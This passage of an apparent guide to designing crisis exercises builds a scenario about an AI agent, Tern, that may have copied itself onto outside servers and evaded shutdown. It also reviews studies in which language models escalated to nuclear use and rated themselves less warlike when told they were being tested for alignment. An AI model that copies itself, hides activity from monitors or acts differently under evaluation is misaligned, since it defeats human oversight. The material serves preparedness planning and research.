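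RAND published its report in October 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026, but its guess about timing turned out to be reasonable. The scenario leaves a week between its two turns, and investigators connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in at Hugging Face a week after the intrusion ended. The evidence for that connection came from OpenAI's own monitoring and records, whereas RAND's players thought mainly about building a government capability to analyse attacks. Anthropic found its three incidents within a day of starting to look. In a revised scenario, players who ask every large developer to search its records should get a useful reply.

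RAND's players also asked for a psychological analysis of their silent enemy, whereas the developers of the real agents could look up each agent's assigned task.

The biggest difference is in how the crisis starts. OpenAI's staff had an alert in June, when nobody had died, and advised that testing could continue. Robot Insurgency opens with an obvious disaster that has killed 26 people, so officials can't practice what may be the most important decision, whether an odd signal is worth waking a minister for.

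### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over steering concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a military exercise that cost about $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations taking part in live and simulated operations. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for future wars, in a conflict set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, led the enemy side, Red, against the American side, Blue, playing a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf.

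Van Riper already distrusted the organisers. In a game the year before, according to War on the Rocks, the control cell told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. When he complained, he was promised that the next exercise would be free and honest.

According to OODA Loop, Van Riper concluded early in Millennium Challenge that Blue was about to attack, so he made the first strike, against a fleet of 16 ships. A retired naval officer studied the simulated hits and judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control cell ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, reports that the control cell chose that number by working out how many ships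 Blue needed to carry on.

General Kernan, who headed the command, gave another account of the sinking in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real ships taking part had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to the same place. The navy would normally have kept its ships over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defences, which had been firing at commercial traffic. The sinking was therefore partly an unintended result of the exercise's design, and it did not show that a real fleet would be lost so easily.

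The control cell went on to restrict Red in many other ways. Van Riper rated how much each would damage an assessment of the concepts:

| Restriction | Reason the organisers gave | Van Riper's rating of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Red could not start major attacks between 9 pm and 9 am | There were too few staff to play around the clock | Significant |
| Red could not slow Blue's deployment in the weeks skipped before play | Blue could not adjust its orders during the gap | Moderate |
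| Terrorists could not shoot down a Blue transport aircraft | The computer handling Blue's deployment could not stop or change its run | Moderate to significant, together with a similar refusal over a tanker aircraft |
| Red could not use chemical weapons | They didn't suit the enemy commander's character, and a later request would have needed a response too secret for the exercise | Significant |
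| From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Red's staff directly | Blue had not made it safe to land its troops, and live landings were due | Very significant |
| Red's forces on two of four islands had to surrender | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate alone, but very significant with the rest of the scripting |

The orders after 29 July included switching on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. When Blue couldn't locate the enemy commander, the organisers scripted his position every day until his planned death on 9 August.

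Many of the reasons were practical. Kernan explained that the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops couldn't wait for a chemical cloud to clear as they would in a war. Van Riper accepted that negotiations could not have been allowed to succeed, though he objected that Blue wouldn't even begin them. But the organisers hadn't told him about many of these limits, and Kernan later regretted using the words "free play".

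Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance. His best defence concerns a raid that the organisers forced on Blue. They cared less about whether the raid succeeded than about whether a commander could absorb new intelligence and plan quickly. Steering players into a situation is reasonable if the organisers then draw conclusions only about what the players do there, and not about whether Blue would have won a war. The command acknowledged in its own final report that the organisers had eventually constrained Red until the end state was scripted, and that this ensured Blue's victory.

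Some of the exercise's results are still valid. From an aircraft, Blue's commander used equipment that cost about $500,000 to keep in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. This shows that the equipment worked in those conditions, regardless of who was winning. Van Riper thought that Red's attempts to hide who was working with whom had tested Blue properly, and that Red's efforts to keep Blue out of the region had worked very well even with the restrictions. He did not want anyone to draw conclusions from Blue's success against missiles, partly because Blue had fired 67 more interceptors than it could have owned by 2007. He thought the command could present the exercise as a whole only as training that had perhaps helped develop some procedures.

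Kernan said that the command took forward only two of its four main concepts. It held back the two that most needed an enemy who was free to respond: effects-based operations, which combine military force with diplomatic and economic pressure, and a system for analysing the enemy's society as a whole.

There were worse mistakes than refloating the fleet. An exercise for thousands of troops can't stop on its fourth day, and Kernan pointed out that a simulation lets organisers go back and try again. The control cell could have recorded the sinking and its possible causes as one result, restarted with the ships farther out, and recorded the second result separately. The Tern organisers will face smaller versions of the same problem. If the ministers solve the crisis in the first half-hour, the facilitator should write down how they did it before asking them to suppose it hadn't worked.

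### Experiments that change one card

Giving an inject to some groups and not to others is a more reliable way to find out what it does. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, did this with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. The researchers randomly told each team that its country could hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, that the neighbour could hack its country's system, that both could, or that neither could.

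The design removed most opportunities for steering. Every team received two cards, even when a card only reported no weakness, so nobody could infer anything from the number of pages. Teams wrote a plan for one crisis and then for a more severe one, and the organisers told them their first plan had no effect on the second crisis. No opponent or umpire responded to their choices.

In the milder crisis, no team used nuclear weapons. Among teams that could hack their neighbour, 41% of those safe from hacking put their nuclear forces on alert, as did 38% of those that could be hacked. Among teams that could not hack, the figure was 28% whether or not they could be hacked. In the severe crisis, 21% of the teams that could hack without being hacked used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those that could both hack and be hacked. None of the other teams did. Being vulnerable tended to make players more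 cautious, although some teams responded by handing launch decisions to junior commanders or machines.

Players can bring their own assumptions even to a strictly scripted simulation. Schneider and colleagues found that players trusted their own hack more than they feared the neighbour's, although the two cards described the hacks in nearly identical words, with the same uncertainty about how long they would last. In the severe crisis, over 30% of the teams without a hack still included one in their plans.

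The percentages for nuclear use are based on few cases. With about 29 teams in each condition, 21% is roughly six teams. The researchers also deliberately made the hack described on the cards exceptionally powerful, while acknowledging that such a capability is unlikely, so their results are evidence of what people do when they believe they have that capability.

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,275 people played 425 three-player games of an online game called SIGNAL. Two players in each game had nuclear weapons. In 216 games they also had "tailored" nuclear weapons, with a smaller blast or an effect on electronics, and in the other 209 they didn't. Players competed for points over five rounds by building infrastructure, gaining resources and holding territory. Lakkaraju and Reddie explained in a talk about the design that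 the game used written rules instead of a control cell and left little to chance.

Adding the tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2%, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than half. When Reddie and Goldblum surveyed people about similar crises, the same weapons did make escalation more likely. An inject that changes people's survey answers may therefore have less effect when they face opponents over several rounds.

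The regression results imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of SIGNAL games. The figure was 9% in Schneider and colleagues' severe crisis. The two experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most, but points, coloured territories and a known final round are obvious candidates. Writers should examine how players win as carefully as they examine the wording of an inject.

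Changing a card may also have no visible effect. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran randomised crisis games for people with at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. Its *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on their strategy.

A government can't assemble 115 cabinets to test Tern, but it can still copy the two cards by giving every group the same pages except one, on which Larkfield's engineers say either that they suspect a thief or that they suspect Tern. A handful of runs is too few to measure the difference this makes, but if two groups behave differently, the organisers will at least know which page to look at.

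### Seven injects for Tern

The writers' first draft covers Tuesday in the first turn and the next two days in the second. They add a column for the action that would prevent each inject.

| Time | Sender and recipient | Content | Question for players | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tuesday, 11 am | The foreign cloud company's lawyer e-mails the justice ministry | The company will delete the suspicious server at 6 pm unless it receives a legal request to keep it | Who can make the request, and should they? | A valid request before 11 am |
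| 2. Tuesday, 2 pm | A newspaper telephones the government's press office | It will report at 4 pm that a Larkfield AI has escaped | What can the government truthfully say? | A public announcement before 2 pm |
| 3. Tuesday, 4 pm | Larkfield telephones the committee's chair | Another version of Tern is still running on Larkfield's own machines | Can the government rely on Larkfield's count? | Nothing |
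| 4. Wednesday, 8 am | Investigators report to the committee | Tern copied itself onto outside servers | How can the government stop the copies? | Nothing |
| 5. Wednesday, 11 am | The cloud company's home government calls the foreign minister | It is angry to have heard the news from the press, and wants technical details of Tern | What should ministers share? | Telling that government on Tuesday |
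| 6. Wednesday, 3 pm | Six more cloud companies e-mail the committee | They have seen the same suspicious traffic | Should ministers order a wider shutdown? | Nothing |
| 7. Thursday, 9 am | The health ministry telephones the committee | A hospital's appointment system has failed, and staff blame Tern | Should ministers treat this as an attack? | Nothing |

Players can prevent only three of the seven injects. Two of the other four can stay. The extra version of Tern was running before the ministers met, so they could have found it sooner but not prevented it. The hospital's failure is an ordinary software fault, which ministers can discover by asking the hospital's engineers. This inject tests whether they have started to blame Tern for unrelated problems.

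Inject 4 is the announcement that would end the argument about the cause, and inject 6 punishes every group equally. The writers rewrite both.

In the rewritten Inject 4, the investigators' report depends on what happened to the server. If ministers had it preserved, the investigators say what was on it. In the version of the exercise where a copy escaped, they find a complete copy of Tern, but nothing to show whether the agent or a thief put it there. In the false-alarm version, they find the customer's own AI model. If the company deleted the server, they have only the traffic records and can't rule out any of the four explanations.

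In the rewritten Inject 6, the writers decide before play how many other copies exist and where, and seal the answer in an envelope. In one version there are three, all with the same cloud company. If ministers asked the large cloud companies to search for the suspicious traffic, that company replies at 3 pm on Wednesday and asks what to do. If they didn't ask, no message arrives, and they may take the silence for success until the facilitator opens the envelope at the debrief.

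The control cell also needs replacements for injects that players prevent. For example, if ministers called the foreign government on Tuesday, its foreign minister thanks them on Wednesday but still asks for Tern's technical details. The ministers have avoided a quarrel, and the organisers still hear them argue about what to share.

Before the first run, two colleagues who haven't seen the list of injects can test it. One does nothing on the scenario's Tuesday, while the other preserves the server, tells the press and calls every relevant government before lunch. If both face the same events on Wednesday, the writers have more injects to rewrite.

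## Ruling on effects nobody has observed, and playing the AI

At 3 pm on Wednesday in the Tern exercise, a cloud company tells ministers that three of its servers are producing the suspicious traffic and asks what to do. Suppose the ministers ask it to suspend all three, and it promises to finish by 6 pm. The control cell then has to decide whether a copy of Tern escapes in those three hours. It can't settle this from the sealed envelope, which lists only the copies that exist beforehand, or from past cases, since nobody has yet had to chase an escaped model from one cloud company to another.

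### Ways to reach a ruling

Wargamers have disagreed for two centuries about how much freedom an umpire should have. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, recounts that umpires in the 1820s used tables and dice to work out the results of Kriegsspiel, an early wargame. By the 1870s many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow for real operations, but this introduced new biases.

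A fixed rule might be that a copy gets away if the company takes more than two hours to respond. Two groups that do the same thing then get the same result, so organisers can compare their decisions. Fixed rules work best when somebody has measured the effect they describe. Without measurements, the two-hour limit is a guess the writers made weeks before the exercise, and it belongs in the invented column of the assumption register.

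An expert umpire can deal with a plan that no rule covers, such as cutting the servers off from the internet but leaving them running to preserve the evidence. A cloud engineer also knows how long a suspension takes. But the engineer doesn't know what Tern would do in the meantime, and a single ruling can mix that guess with real knowledge so that nobody can separate them afterwards. Having the engineer rule in two steps, first on when each server stops and then on whether a copy has moved by then, helps keep the two apart. The US Naval War College also describes a compromise, in which rules produce the result and the lead umpire may change it.

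Dice with stated odds let the control cell admit that it doesn't know the result. Announcing the odds before rolling also makes it harder for the umpire to choose a result that suits the schedule, as the control cell did with the sunken ships in Millennium Challenge. But somebody still has to supply the odds. A 50% chance can mean that half of such orders fail or that nobody has any idea how many do, and the roll is the same either way. With only a few runs, luck can also look like a finding. At 50%, there is a one in four chance that three groups will all get the same result.

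In a matrix game, a player says what they want to happen and why it should work, and others say why it might not. For the suspension, a minister could argue that one technician can stop all three servers from the same screen and that nobody has announced the order. Someone else could answer that three hours is a long time, and that whoever deleted the first server may be watching the others. This method favours people who argue well, but it is probably the most useful one when the true odds are unknown, because it leaves a list of reasons that specialists can check later.

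Turning the arguments into odds can count the same reasons twice. In the exercise that Epstein studied, an action with a stated chance of 50% needed 11 or more on a 20-sided die. Each reason in favour added one to the roll and each reason against subtracted one, up to a limit of three either way, so a player with three reasons for and one against had a 60% chance. The stated odds averaged 58.5% over 378 actions, and the rules, which also gave bonuses for resources, raised the average to 74.3%. The stated odds presumably already reflected many of the same reasons.

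Mouat, a wargame designer whose methods Epstein adapts, has everyone estimate the odds privately and then reveal their answers together. In groups of fewer than about 20, the umpire uses the median, which limits the influence of extreme answers. If five advisers put the suspension's chances at 10%, 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the umpire uses 50%. Mouat would also record the spread, which matters more here because it shows that the advisers don't know the odds.

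### One shutdown order at three different odds

Suppose the order succeeds if no copy of Tern is running anywhere on Thursday morning, and fails if a copy moves to a company in a third country before the suspension is complete. On Wednesday evening, ministers have to decide what else to do without knowing which has happened. On average, a precaution is worth taking if the chance of failure multiplied by the damage it would prevent is greater than its cost. With some invented costs, the decisions look like this:

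| Precaution | Cost | Damage prevented if a copy gets away | 20% chance the order works | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask other cloud companies to search overnight | $0.1 million | $4 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep engineers on standby at hospitals and power companies | $1 million | $4 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suspend 300 other accounts that exchanged data with the servers | $12 million | $16 million | Yes | No | No |

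At 20%, for example, there is an 80% chance that a copy gets away, so suspending the 300 accounts costs $12 million and prevents an average of $12.8 million in damage. At 50%, it prevents an average of only $8 million, less than it costs. The overnight search is worthwhile at all three odds, so the organisers can recommend preparing for it without knowing how an escaped model behaves. The other two recommendations depend on the actual odds, which nobody knows.

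The choice of odds also affects what ministers face on Thursday. Suppose the control cell rolls a 12. At 20% the order needs a 17 or more, so it fails. A company in the third country reports the traffic at 8 am, and ministers need help from a government they haven't spoken to. When the health ministry calls an hour later about the hospital's broken appointment system, ministers will probably take the problem for an attack. At 50% the order needs an 11 or more, and at 80% it needs a 5 or more, so the same roll succeeds. No new traffic appears, and ministers have to decide how long to wait before telling the public that the danger is over.

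Since the Tern exercise is meant to find problems, the control cell doesn't need to roll. It can collect Wednesday's decisions and spend 15 minutes on each version of Thursday. It can also ask ministers how sure they would have to be that the order had worked before they sent the engineers home. On the figures above, the answer should be 75%. If half the committee says 50% and the other half says 99%, the organisers have found a disagreement that would matter in a real emergency, whatever the true odds.

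### Choosing who plays the AI

In the first run, Tern is a scripted event. Its copies follow the script whatever the players do, so every group faces the same agent. This suits an exercise about ministers, who would see little of Tern except reports from cloud companies, but it can't show whether Tern would find a clever way to counter a good response.

If the facilitator plays Tern instead, Tern can react, and the organisers don't need another person. But the facilitator then decides both what Tern attempts and whether it succeeds. A facilitator who thinks the ministers are having too easy a time can make Tern more cunning and the rulings harsher at the same time, perhaps without noticing.

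A human red cell separates those jobs. Its players need a card that lists Tern's goal, what Tern can do and what it knows. For example, Tern might want the answers to its hacking test, not know that the test has ended, and be able to copy itself only to servers for which it has a password. The card should also specify whether Tern tries to hide its activity from the people monitoring it, since an AI might do so. The red cell should sit in another room and receive only the information Tern could have. Otherwise, a player who has heard the ministers plan the suspension will find it hard to act as if it were a surprise.

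Players tend to portray the AI as a spy or a film villain if their role card doesn't give it a goal. Rolling dice to set the AI's values, as in the AI Futures Project exercise that Adler described, stops the other players from assuming that it is hostile or safe.

One objection to the exercise is that having only one or a few people play the AI understates how many separate goals there might be. Copies of the same model are equally capable, but they can have different instructions. Suppose a thief took Tern and started three copies. One might be collecting passwords for the thief and another sending fake invoices for a buyer, while the third still has its old instructions and is looking for the answers to the test. A single player would naturally make the copies cooperate, and ministers would learn to expect a coordinated opponent. With three players who can't talk to one another, one copy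 might expose another by accident.

Adding AI players doesn't always make a simulation more realistic. If one company runs most of the world's AI agents on nearly identical instructions, one player can reasonably represent all of that company's agents, and a few others can represent the rest. The writers should decide how much computing power each group of copies has before they decide how many people will play the AIs.

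### What language models do as players

A language model could also play Tern or the ministers. Most evidence on how models behave in such roles comes from simulated wars, so it is more useful for judging the method than for predicting an AI emergency.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight simulated countries. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that all five models they tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Companies have since replaced all these models several times.

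Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. Each turn, each leader chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choices. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

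GPT-5.2 went that far in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The software also sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and this produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. The model's own choices were already drastic, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, but a reader who looked only at the outcomes would think it had chosen all-out war.

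In League and Dawson (2026), *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, by contrast, models playing two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute avoided war over several turns. They avoided it again when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may drive escalation. Panda and Reddie instead blame training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson can't tell which explanation is right. In their game, unlike Payne's, players initially had no set goals and could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. A designer could separate the effects of these two differences by running the same crisis with and without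 an objective, and with and without a menu. Thirty runs of each combination would make 120 games, which would be hard to arrange with cabinets but easy with software.

Some older evidence suggests that goals matter. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) simulated a dispute between two invented countries 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. When both leaders were instructed to avoid war at all costs, they fought in one of the 20 runs. They fought in four when one leader was willing to start a war, and in 14 when both were. For Tern, the sentence describing the agent's goal may therefore determine much of what a model playing the agent does.

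The language of the instructions can change the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival and win immediately, and ran each version 30 times. When neither country was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, the figures were 40% and 0%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

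Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language in which Claude Sonnet had to reason separately. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when it had to reason in English and in 37% when it had to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. In the original test, which didn't include an instruction to reason in English, the launch rate for the same English scenario was 40%, so adding that instruction raised it to 93%. An organiser who added such an instruction so that everyone could read the transcript could therefore change the outcome of the exercise.

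The prompt deliberately left out civilians and ethics, but Claude Sonnet still raised moral concerns in 13 of the 30 English runs where its side was winning. It launched in one of those 13 runs and in 11 of the other 17. This fits a hypothesis by Emery, cited in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), that abstract, computer-assisted wargames escalate more because they hide the ethical costs of conflict, though it doesn't prove that the moral concerns caused the restraint. If a model plays a minister in the Tern exercise, the briefing should mention the patients and employees who depend on the servers.

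In a more recent experiment, reported in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average rating fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for every model. Without that sentence, the chance of success influenced the ratings most for 17 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the most influence for 12. This was largely because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to casualties.

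Few of these studies show how closely models resemble people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American students who had played four crisis simulations. The models read the same briefings and chose from the same menus. Depending on the model, they picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. The menus had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students between about 17% and 33% of the time. In the second round, the models therefore matched the students hardly more often than chance.

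Another group of students might have disagreed with the first one just as often, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that the models played badly. But they are a poor basis for using a model to predict what a cabinet would do, particularly in a second turn. The explanations in Solopova and colleagues' study also stressed cooperation and stability, with little adversarial reasoning, whereas Payne's players never made a concession. Neither study shows that models have a fixed temperament a designer could rely on.

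A language model isn't necessarily good at playing an escaped AI, even though it is an AI itself. When told that it has escaped, it writes a story about what such a system would do, and its training data includes plenty of science fiction. A sealed test with real tools and a real task, like Zhou and Freeman's tests of copying, is better evidence of what Tern might do than any role-play.

### Models as scenario writers and referees

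Hogan and Brennen's program, Snow Globe, can use language models for every part of a written exercise, from the scenario to the analysis afterwards. They demonstrated it on HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents in which participants randomly draw an incident and then a series of injects. A single AI player answered for the whole group. The simulation took less than a minute on an ordinary graphics processor, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more.

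Hogan and Brennen noted that the player considered people and institutions as well as the technical problem. They showed that a model could complete the exercise, but did not compare its answers with those of a real incident team. With only one player, nobody could interrupt, misunderstand a colleague or refuse to cooperate. An organisation usually holds a tabletop to find out where its lawyer and its engineer disagree, and an exercise with one player may not reveal that.

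In Snow Globe's wargames, a model also acts as umpire and is told to combine the players' plans into a plausible account of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions was enough to produce outside events that no player had planned. When the results were poor, the model had usually repeated itself or invented plans for the players. In the Tern exercise, a minister who had asked for three servers to be suspended might read that she had shut down the country's banks. Hogan and Brennen regard the model's tendency to make things up as essential to this kind of game, since an umpire has to invent events. When an incident has no precedent, this need for invention makes it harder to tell a mistake from a reasonable guess.

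To measure how much an AI judge's rulings vary, Epstein had AI judges rule again on those 378 actions from nine games about the break-in at Hugging Face and what investigators could later prove. The dice rolls stayed the same, so any change in a result came from the judge. In one version, the judge started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it. In another, the judge set the number itself.

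When judges ruled a second time, those who started from the rulebook changed 3% to 6% of their own results, while those who set the number themselves changed 14% to 16%. Switching to another company's model changed about three percentage points more results than having the same model rule again, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference. An organiser choosing an AI referee should therefore consider how much freedom to give it before considering which model to buy.

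The total number of successes can hide these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successes rose by only eight because the changes went both ways. Which results change matters more than the total. One published finding was that a new generation of agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games. This finding rested on only 15 rulings, and under the panel the agents did so in all nine games. Another finding, that a condition on releasing future agents was adopted in every game, rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every change of referee except in one repeat run, when it held in eight.

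The judges also gave little warning of uncertainty. Each panel member could answer that it wasn't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 56%. The panel didn't disagree more about the rulings it later reversed than about the others. If such a panel were asked whether a copy of Tern would get away in three hours, it would probably give a confident number, although nobody knows the answer.

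Epstein, who belongs to the organisation that created the exercise, stresses that the study measures how rulings change, not which are right. The players followed a fixed script and never responded to a ruling, so the study can't show how a changed result would affect the rest of a game. Its advice is still useful to organisers, who should record the referee's method and exact settings, have it rule twice on the same actions, and count the rulings behind each conclusion. In the Tern exercise, everything ministers do on Thursday may follow from a single ruling, so the report shouldn't present what they did as a finding about escaped AI.

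A human still has to take responsibility for the ruling. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), James Moorhouse accepts that a model can often draft a decent one. But he argues that when a senior player disputes it in front of everybody, someone with enough standing has to decide and defend the decision. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, not a tested result, but it seems plausible when the players are ministers.

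### Where more runs help

A model can play more games overnight than a government could hold in a decade, but somebody then has to read them. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would take 52 hours. Software can sort the transcripts, but a person who knows the subject has to decide which deserve attention and check what the software discarded.

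The extra runs are most useful for finding possibilities, because one good idea can make it worth reading a hundred bad ones. The Tern writers could ask several models, separately and in different words, how a copy-sized amount of data might have left Larkfield's network. Most answers would repeat the four explanations the writers already have. But one might be that a contractor's backup had started on the wrong night. If an engineer confirmed that this was possible, the writers could add it to the grid, even if the model couldn't estimate how likely it was.

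Models can also help find gaps in the script. One could play the committee 200 times, instructed to be cautious in some runs and reckless in others. If in one run it asked for the suspicious server to be moved to a government laboratory, the writers might find that they had no inject for that, and they could write one before a real minister made the same request.

But repeated runs are not independent evidence. A thousand games with one model mostly show that model's tendencies. Using several models only partly solves this, because they share some of those tendencies. Solopova and colleagues found slightly higher agreement among the models alone than among the models and students together. If 900 out of 1,000 simulated cabinets order a shutdown, the organisers have learned something about how models respond to their prompt, but they can't conclude that real ministers would be 90% likely to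 order one.

With little extra work, the organisers can test how closely a model resembles a real committee. Before the first run, they have the model play the committee, then seal its decisions along with the writers' forecasts. Having a second group of officials play the same version would show how much real committees differ from each other. If the model's decisions match each group's about as closely as the two groups' decisions match each other, the organisers could reasonably use the model to rehearse small changes to the injects.

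A model still couldn't replace the officials in the exercise itself, because the exercise is meant to find out what they lack. A model playing the justice minister can send the foreign cloud company a legal request just by writing that it has gone out. A real minister has to ask an official who can sign the request, and may discover that the only person with the authority is on a plane.

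## Recording an exercise and judging what its results support

If the justice minister finds that the only person who can sign the request is on a plane, somebody has to write it down at the time, because an hour later most people at the table may remember only that the committee was slow. Exercise organisers often neglect this work. Of the 14 papers on tabletop exercises that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed, three dealt with assessing participants, and only one of those went beyond unstructured impressions. Six discussed how well the exercise had worked, but none used a specific research method to assess this.

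### What to write down

RAND's notetakers record both the needs players state and those they only imply. This suits a two-hour discussion, but it can mix what players said with what the notetaker thought they meant.

The Tern organisers could use two notetakers, one for the players and one for the control cell. The second would record the facilitator's remarks, the answers to players' questions and the time each inject actually arrives. Both would put their interpretations in a separate column.

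| What to record | Example from the Tern exercise | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Private judgements before discussion | A minister writes that there is a 30% chance Tern copied itself, and wants the server switched off | Organisers can see who later changes their mind |
| Decisions, with times and reasons | After 20 minutes, the committee decides to keep the server because it may hold the only evidence | The same decision for a different reason could be a different finding |
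| Information requested | The foreign minister asks which country's law covers the server | A real committee might need the same answer |
| Options rejected | The committee considers cutting the server off from the internet but leaving it on, and decides this is too risky | Otherwise, nobody can tell a rejected idea from one that never came up |
| Rulings disputed | An adviser doubts that the company would delete evidence after a call from a government | Some results may depend on that ruling |
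| Private judgements after play | The first minister now puts the chance at 60% and still wants the server switched off | The discussion may have hidden a disagreement |

Players should write their final judgements before the facilitator opens the sealed envelope, because knowing the answer will change how they remember their reasoning. The organisers should keep every player's estimate as well as the average, since the size of the disagreement gives some sense of the uncertainty. For the same reason, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked in a pilot study how far skilled forecasters and subject experts disagreed about the probability of nuclear use.

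### Why a consensus can mislead

Suppose seven of 12 players privately want the server switched off and five want it kept. The player acting as prime minister speaks first and wants to keep it, and the next two speakers agree. The fourth would rather switch it off but doesn't feel strongly, and assumes the others are better informed. The facilitator, who has 15 minutes left, says, "So we're keeping it." Nobody objects, and the notetaker records a unanimous decision, although only three people have argued for it.

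The consensus is still evidence of what this group decided, and real committees reach decisions in a similar way. But it's weak evidence of what the members think, and a different first speaker might have led the group to the opposite decision. The facilitator also belongs to the organising team, unlike the chair of a real committee. If the final notes show that five players would still switch the server off, the organisers should report that the group decided to keep it on and that five players privately disagreed.

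### Sorting the results

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) uses the term "game artifacts" for defects in a simulation that corrupt the link between causes and effects. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, had watched the college's Global War Game in 2000. A small cell of organisers played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressured it into deciding quickly and aggressively. This let commanders strike first, and they won overwhelmingly. The game was then judged to have shown the value of fast command using networked computers, but Rubel thought the unrealistic leadership invalidated that conclusion.

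To catch such mistakes, organisers can label each result as caused by the players, caused by the script, or undetermined. "Script" here means everything the organisers supplied, including rulings and time limits.

1. Describe the result as something players did or failed to do, and count the groups that did it.
2. List everything from the organisers that could have led to it.
3. Ask whether a different choice by the players would have changed the result. If not, the script caused it.
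4. If it would have, look for a cause that the players brought with them, such as a belief about how their own department works. If nothing from the organisers pushed them the same way, the players caused the result.
5. Call everything else undetermined, and write down what change in another run could settle it.

Two people who didn't write the scenario should do this separately and then compare their answers.

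Suppose the first Tern group fails to save the suspicious server. The company's e-mail arrives at 11 am in the story, with a 6 pm deadline. The control cell counts five minutes of discussion as an hour, so the committee has 35 minutes. After 15 minutes the newspaper calls, and the players talk about the press until the deadline passes.

This result is too broad to sort, so the organisers divide it. They attribute the missed deadline to the script, because the writers chose both the deadline and the speed of the clock. It therefore does not support the conclusion that the government needs more than seven hours to make a legal request. But the notes also show that the justice and foreign ministers named different offices when asked who could make the request. No briefing had mentioned the subject, so the disagreement came from the players, and the organisers can telephone both offices the next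 day to find out who was right.

It is unclear why the committee switched from the server to the press. The ministers may care more about publicity than evidence, or any new message might have distracted them. In another run, the organisers could delay the newspaper's call until after the deadline and see whether the committee finishes with the server first.

The confusion over the two offices is the most useful of these results because it doesn't depend on Tern. Rubel gives a similar example from a homeland security game, in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally and could not just expect it.

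Artefacts can also arise because players know they are in a game. Rubel found that players tend to take more risks than they would in reality, partly because no lives are at stake and nothing happens after the last move. In Cold War games, players often left amphibious ships in exposed positions and lost them. Tern's ministers might likewise order a shutdown more readily because they won't have to face unpaid workers on Friday.

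### How much four runs can show

Suppose four groups play exactly the same version of Tern, and all four decide to keep the server. This is only weak evidence that almost any such committee would do so. If only 40% of committees would, all four groups would still keep it about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). The usual 95% interval excludes rates that would produce this result less than 2.5% of the time. The lowest remaining rate is 0.025^(1/4), or about 40%, so the interval runs from about 40% to 100%.

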